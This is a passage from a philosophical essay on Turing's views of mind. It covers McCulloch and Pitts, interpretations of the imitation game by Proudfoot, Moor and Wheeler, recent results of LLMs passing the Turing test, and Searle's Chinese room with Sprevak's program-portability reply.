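Gonçalves reads Turing as a realist who conjectured that human beings really have a mechanical "mindbrain" and intended to build a digital replica of it. On this reading, whether a machine could think was an empirical question that scientists and engineers would settle as they made progress. The 1948 remark about the infant's cortex fits this reading better than the agnostic one, because it is a conjecture about what the cortex is. The realist reading needs qualifying, though, because Turing's changes of mind suggest that he was surer that the brain is a machine than that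 it is a computer.

At the other extreme, Daylight (2023) argues in *True Turing* that Turing was an idealist, roughly someone who thinks reality is fundamentally mental, and that he took this view from Eddington and other Cambridge thinkers. Stacewicz and colleagues reply that Turing also read materialists, and that his late work on how patterns form in plants and animals was meant to explain a world that exists independently of anyone's mind. Their reply seems convincing, since what someone reads is poor evidence of what they believe.

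Gonçalves's reading fits Sprevak's chapter most easily, because on that reading Turing was trying to find out how the human mind works. The agnostic reading also fits, as long as Sprevak means only that Turing contributed to the idea that mental activity is computation, not that he held the finished theory. Turing could use a computational model without deciding what minds are ultimately made of, just as a psychologist can when studying memory. Even if Daylight were right, Turing would still have influenced McCulloch and Pitts, because they used his 1936 mathematics and not his philosophy.

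### From neurons to psychology

The 1943 paper had little effect on the people who studied real neurons. It offered them no testable predictions, and according to Piccinini they largely ignored it. Even McCulloch and Pitts made no direct use of the theory in their later laboratory work.

Mathematicians and engineers were much keener on the McCulloch and Pitts paper. John von Neumann used its diagrams of neurons, with credit, in his 1945 design for the EDVAC, an early electronic computer. Turing studied that design, and by 1946 he was using the same notation to draw circuits. So before he designed his own networks, he knew at least at second hand of McCulloch and Pitts's theory, which had built on his paper on the clerk from ten years earlier.

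The 1943 paper's influence on psychology is harder to trace. In *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, on The Brains Blog, Piccinini says that the paper contributed to the origin of computational psychology, artificial neural networks and AI. It also helped motivate functionalism, the philosophical view that a state is a pain or a belief because of the part it plays in the mind, not because of what it is made of. But Piccinini says elsewhere that the paper was not the only source of computational theories of mind.

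The computer was probably another source. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that were meant to solve problems by the same steps as people. The programs worked with symbols and did not model neurons, so Newell and Simon needed a computer more than they needed the work of McCulloch and Pitts. Stacewicz and colleagues call Turing's abstract machine the blueprint for digital computers. If they are right, Turing also influenced psychology through the computer, though engineers had practical reasons to build computers and might have done so without him.

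There is also some evidence that several people were reaching similar ideas at once. *The New Machine*, a history of machines and logic in the late 1940s, names Turing, von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as the first to discuss a new kind of machine that would behave less mechanically. It suggests the idea was "in the air" around 1948 and probably didn't come from explicit influence among them. This makes it harder to credit any one of them with what psychologists did next.

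Sprevak's stronger claim, that work in mathematical logic can "spark a revolution in psychology", does not depend on Turing alone, and is easier to defend for logic as a whole than for Turing's paper. McCulloch and Pitts took their notation from Rudolf Carnap, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, and named Church and Kleene alongside Turing when they discussed computability. Turing's paper gave them a way to connect their neurons with computation, but McCulloch had already connected neurons with logic.

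## What does the imitation game tell us about minds?

Turing's most famous discussion of thinking, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), doesn't depend on any theory of neurons. Turing began by asking whether machines can think. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", a Gallup poll could settle it, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with one about a game.

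### How the game works

A man, a woman and a questioner take part in the game. The questioner sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the man and which is the woman. X and Y type their answers so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to mislead the questioner. If asked about his hair, he might say that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the questioner, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

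Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the questioner will guess wrong as often as before. At first he leaves it unclear whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or just a human. Later he has a man play against the machine, and most people now think the machine's task is to pass for human.

Typing keeps looks and voices out of the game but lets the questioner raise almost any subject. In one of Turing's examples, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The right answer is 105721. The player has forgotten to carry a 1 from the tens to the hundreds, which is the kind of slip a human clerk makes. Turing doesn't point out the mistake. If a machine always answered instantly and correctly, the questioner would soon recognise it as a machine.

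Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. According to Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, he thought in a radio discussion two years later that it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed the test with no restrictions on the questions. The two forecasts needn't conflict, because fooling three people in ten for five minutes is much easier than fooling people through a long interrogation.

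Gonçalves argues that Turing can only have meant the game as a thought experiment. Turing's paper gives this some support. He answers the suggestion that someone should try the game straight away by saying that he is asking about imaginable computers, not the ones that existed in 1950. But he had already tried something similar. His 1948 report describes a test in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a person following a written chess program, and has to tell which. Turing called this an idealised form of an experiment he had done.

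### What happened when people played it

Proudfoot wrote in 2024 that no reported test had met Turing's conditions. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, came much closer. They recruited nearly 300 people in two groups, one of students and one found online. Each questioner held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers told some programs to adopt a humanlike persona.

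| Program | How often questioners took it for the human | How often they identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% | 79% |

When GPT-4.5 used its persona, questioners judged it to be human more often than the real people. Without the persona, it did worse than chance but still met Turing's forecast, since questioners identified it less than 70 per cent of the time. Whether it passed depends on Turing's pass mark, which scholars disagree about. Proudfoot lists three candidates: the 70 per cent forecast, doing better than chance, and fooling the questioner as often as the man does when he pretends to be a woman. Jones and Bergen didn't run the man-and-woman game, but a man would have to fool the questioner almost three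 times in four to match GPT-4.5 at its best.

ELIZA's score is a reason for caution about what the game measures. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns people's remarks back into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o, which can discuss almost anything. Telling GPT-4.5 what persona to adopt also doubled its score without giving it any new knowledge, so success in a five-minute game seems to depend in good part on manner.

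### Passing for human and thinking like one

The abstract and opening of *Turing's model of the mind* don't mention the imitation game, which has its own chapter in *The Turing Guide*. If we apply Sprevak's distinction between AI and cognitive science, a machine that does well in the game is an achievement in AI, but its success doesn't show that it produces its answers the way a person does.

The game may even be worse evidence about whether a machine uses a human method than an ordinary psychology experiment. Psychologists who study people's timing and mistakes can usually assume that nobody is faking, but in the imitation game the machine is supposed to fake. A program could add 34957 and 70764 almost instantly by a method no person uses, wait thirty seconds, and leave out a carry on purpose. Its timing and mistake would then look like evidence of a human method.

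Turing seems to have accepted that a thinking machine might not think as people do. He considers the objection that machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from human thought. He calls this objection very strong, because such a machine could fail the game, but he replies that we needn't worry about it if a machine can play well. Turing therefore treats passing the game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary.

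Other parts of the 1950 paper come closer to cognitive science. Turing says that to make a machine mimic a human clerk in a complex operation, one has to ask the clerk how he does it and turn his answer into instructions. He also says that the use of electricity in both brains and computers is only a superficial similarity, since Charles Babbage had designed a purely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. He says that anyone looking for real similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function". Computational psychologists look for much the same thing, but a machine can win the imitation game without anyone finding such analogies.

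### Why would winning show that a machine thinks?

Philosophers disagree about how Turing linked winning the game to thinking. On the usual, behaviourist interpretation, thinking is just behaving in the right way. Ned Block described the test's conception of intelligence as a disposition to give sensible verbal responses to whatever someone says. He objected to it by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation and looks up the next one. This machine would behave perfectly without working anything out.

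James Moor interpreted the test as a source of evidence. We can't observe other people's thinking, but we explain what they do by supposing that certain processes go on inside them. Moor argued that we could learn about a computer's thinking in the same way, so passing a rigorous test would be good evidence that a machine thinks. On this inductive reading, we could change our minds if we opened the machine and found Block's table of replies. The evidence is also weaker if an unthinking program can easily do well, so ELIZA's 23 per cent counts against relying on short conversations.

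Proudfoot (2020) rejects both interpretations in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, and asks why a behaviourist would bother with a questioner, a human rival and a deception instead of just giving the machine a set of tasks. Fooling the questioner doesn't even show that the machine behaved like a person, since the questioner may be gullible. This is a good argument against the behaviourist interpretation, which makes the game look needlessly complicated.

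Proudfoot's case against Moor is weaker. She relies partly on a 1952 radio discussion with Turing, where the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes". Proudfoot says that Turing agreed, while Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, says only that Turing didn't object. Either way, the result can still be evidence of what is inside the machine even if the judge can't look there during the test, just as a patient's temperature can be evidence of an infection that the doctor can't see.

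Proudfoot's interpretation starts from Turing's 1948 report, where he calls intelligence an "emotional concept" and says that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence is what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. Many philosophers think red is such a concept, and that something is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. Similarly, she proposes that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average questioner in an unrestricted imitation game.

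An average questioner is one who isn't an expert on machines. The condition "in the actual world" rules out Block's machine, because the table it needs is too large to exist. If intelligence depends partly on the observer's response, it makes sense to test the observer, which explains why Turing could replace "Can machines think?" with a question about how often someone is fooled.

Turing wrote about when people *regard* something as intelligent, but Proudfoot needs him to mean when they are right to do so. Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning readers about prejudice. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot (2022) replies that Turing can't have seen the observer's response as merely a source of error, because the game depends on it. That is a fair point, but the game also hides the machine, as someone worried about prejudice against machines would do. The 1948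 passage seems compatible with both interpretations.

Proudfoot also concludes that Turing did not hold a computational theory of mind. On such a theory, the right computational structure is enough for having a mind. If thinking depends partly on observers, no structure inside a machine or brain is enough by itself. This would be a problem for anyone who credits Turing with the finished theory, but less of a problem for a psychologist who wants to explain human reasoning as computation. Even if being red depends on how things look to people, a physicist can still explain which properties of a tomato's surface make it look red. Computation might similarly explain how people do the things that make them appear intelligent.

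### Is intelligence like red or like water?

Wheeler agrees with Proudfoot that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but argues that she has chosen the wrong kind of response-dependence. On the account of red that Wheeler uses, being red is just looking red to the right people in the right light. People also originally identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted, but they were identifying a substance whose nature they didn't yet know. Chemists have since found that water is H2O, so a liquid could look and taste exactly right and still not be water.

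Proudfoot says that evidence of a machine's inner computation isn't evidence of intelligence. Wheeler concludes from this that she treats intelligence like the colour red, which depends on how things look to observers. He thinks intelligence is more like water, which we recognise by its appearance but which has an underlying nature. On his view, when a machine fools the questioner, we provisionally count it as intelligent and assume that it has whatever computational organisation intelligence consists in. If we later find that it doesn't, we can withdraw that judgement.

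Turing thought that people who understand how a machine works tend to stop calling what it does thinking, so he barred experts from being questioners. Wheeler argues that if intelligence, like red, depends on people's responses, an expert who refuses to call a machine intelligent is mistaken only because her responses differ from those of people who know less. Proudfoot might answer that expertise distorts judgement, as tinted glasses distort colour. That seems odd, since knowing how something works usually improves our judgement of it. Wheeler's account offers a better reason why the expert can be wrong, namely that the machine has the right organisation.

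Wheeler also suspects that Proudfoot's account is circular, because it explains a machine's intelligence by a questioner's judgement, and judging itself requires intelligence. This would be a serious problem if she were defining intelligence, but she offers only a sufficient condition for intelligence in computers. Wheeler himself presents the circularity as a threat, not a refutation. Proudfoot said in 2022 that she would answer him in a forthcoming paper.

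The evidence that Turing held the view Wheeler attributes to him is weak. Turing said that the properties of the object matter as much as the observer, but this is a much weaker claim than that intelligence has a hidden computational nature. Wheeler's account still has an advantage as a view of the test, because the game would help to identify which things are intelligent, and cognitive scientists could then investigate what they have in common. In practice this is close to Moor's view, since on both views what we find inside the machine can overturn the result.

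### The Chinese room

A well-known thought experiment is meant to show that a machine could pass the test without understanding anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese, but he matches the shapes to the rules and sends out symbols that are excellent answers. To the people outside, the room seems to contain a Chinese speaker.

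Searle is doing the job of Turing's human clerk. His target is what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program really understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
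3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rule book and the notes he makes, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

David Cole and others think that this answer misses a possibility. Suppose someone asks in Chinese where the speaker lives and what he had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle's home or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone with different beliefs and memories, whose mind the program has produced. Searle's ignorance of Chinese then shows only that he doesn't understand the questions. The objection exposes a gap in the argument, but it gives no reason to think that a second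 mind exists.

Searle also argues more generally that a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, which can never produce meaning. Sprevak's view that computation has to involve representation need not contradict this, because the symbols in the room represent things, at least to the people outside, without Searle understanding them. Some philosophers suggest connecting the program to a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with actual hamburgers. Searle replies that the cameras would only give him more symbols to manipulate.

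### Could the room run any program?

Sprevak (2007) attacks the second step in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*. Searle doesn't know which program is supposed to produce understanding, so he has to assume he could run it, whichever program it is. Sprevak argues that Searle takes this assumption from the Church–Turing thesis, that the thesis doesn't support it, and that the assumption is false.

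The thesis is about what a clerk can calculate, not which programs she can carry out, so the man in the room might need a different program to produce the same answers. Because strong AI is a claim about running the right program, his failure to understand Chinese doesn't count against it if he is running a different one.

Sprevak concludes that someone could accept what Searle says about the room and still hold that understanding consists in running a program, as long as it is a program the room can't run. Filipović (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, objects that this reply is not enough by itself. Sprevak agrees with Searle that there is no understanding in the room. Filipović argues that Sprevak can keep his conclusions only by giving up part of his criticism or adopting one of the standard replies to Searle.

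Even if Sprevak is right, Searle's argument still applies to much of its original target. Searle was responding to programs of the 1970s that answered questions about simple stories, and a patient person could follow those programs by hand. The same is probably true of GPT-4.5. A language model works by doing an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which a clerk with enough paper and time could do one after another. Anyone who objects that doing them one at a time is no longer running the same program would need to explain why the order matters to understanding. For programs like these, a defender of strong AI still needs something like Cole's reply.

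Nobody knows what program the brain runs, if it runs one, or whether a person could carry out that program with pencil and paper. Searle's thought experiment therefore can't rule out a computational theory of the human mind in advance. But a theorist who relies on Sprevak's reply has to say what the brain does that the man in the room could not.
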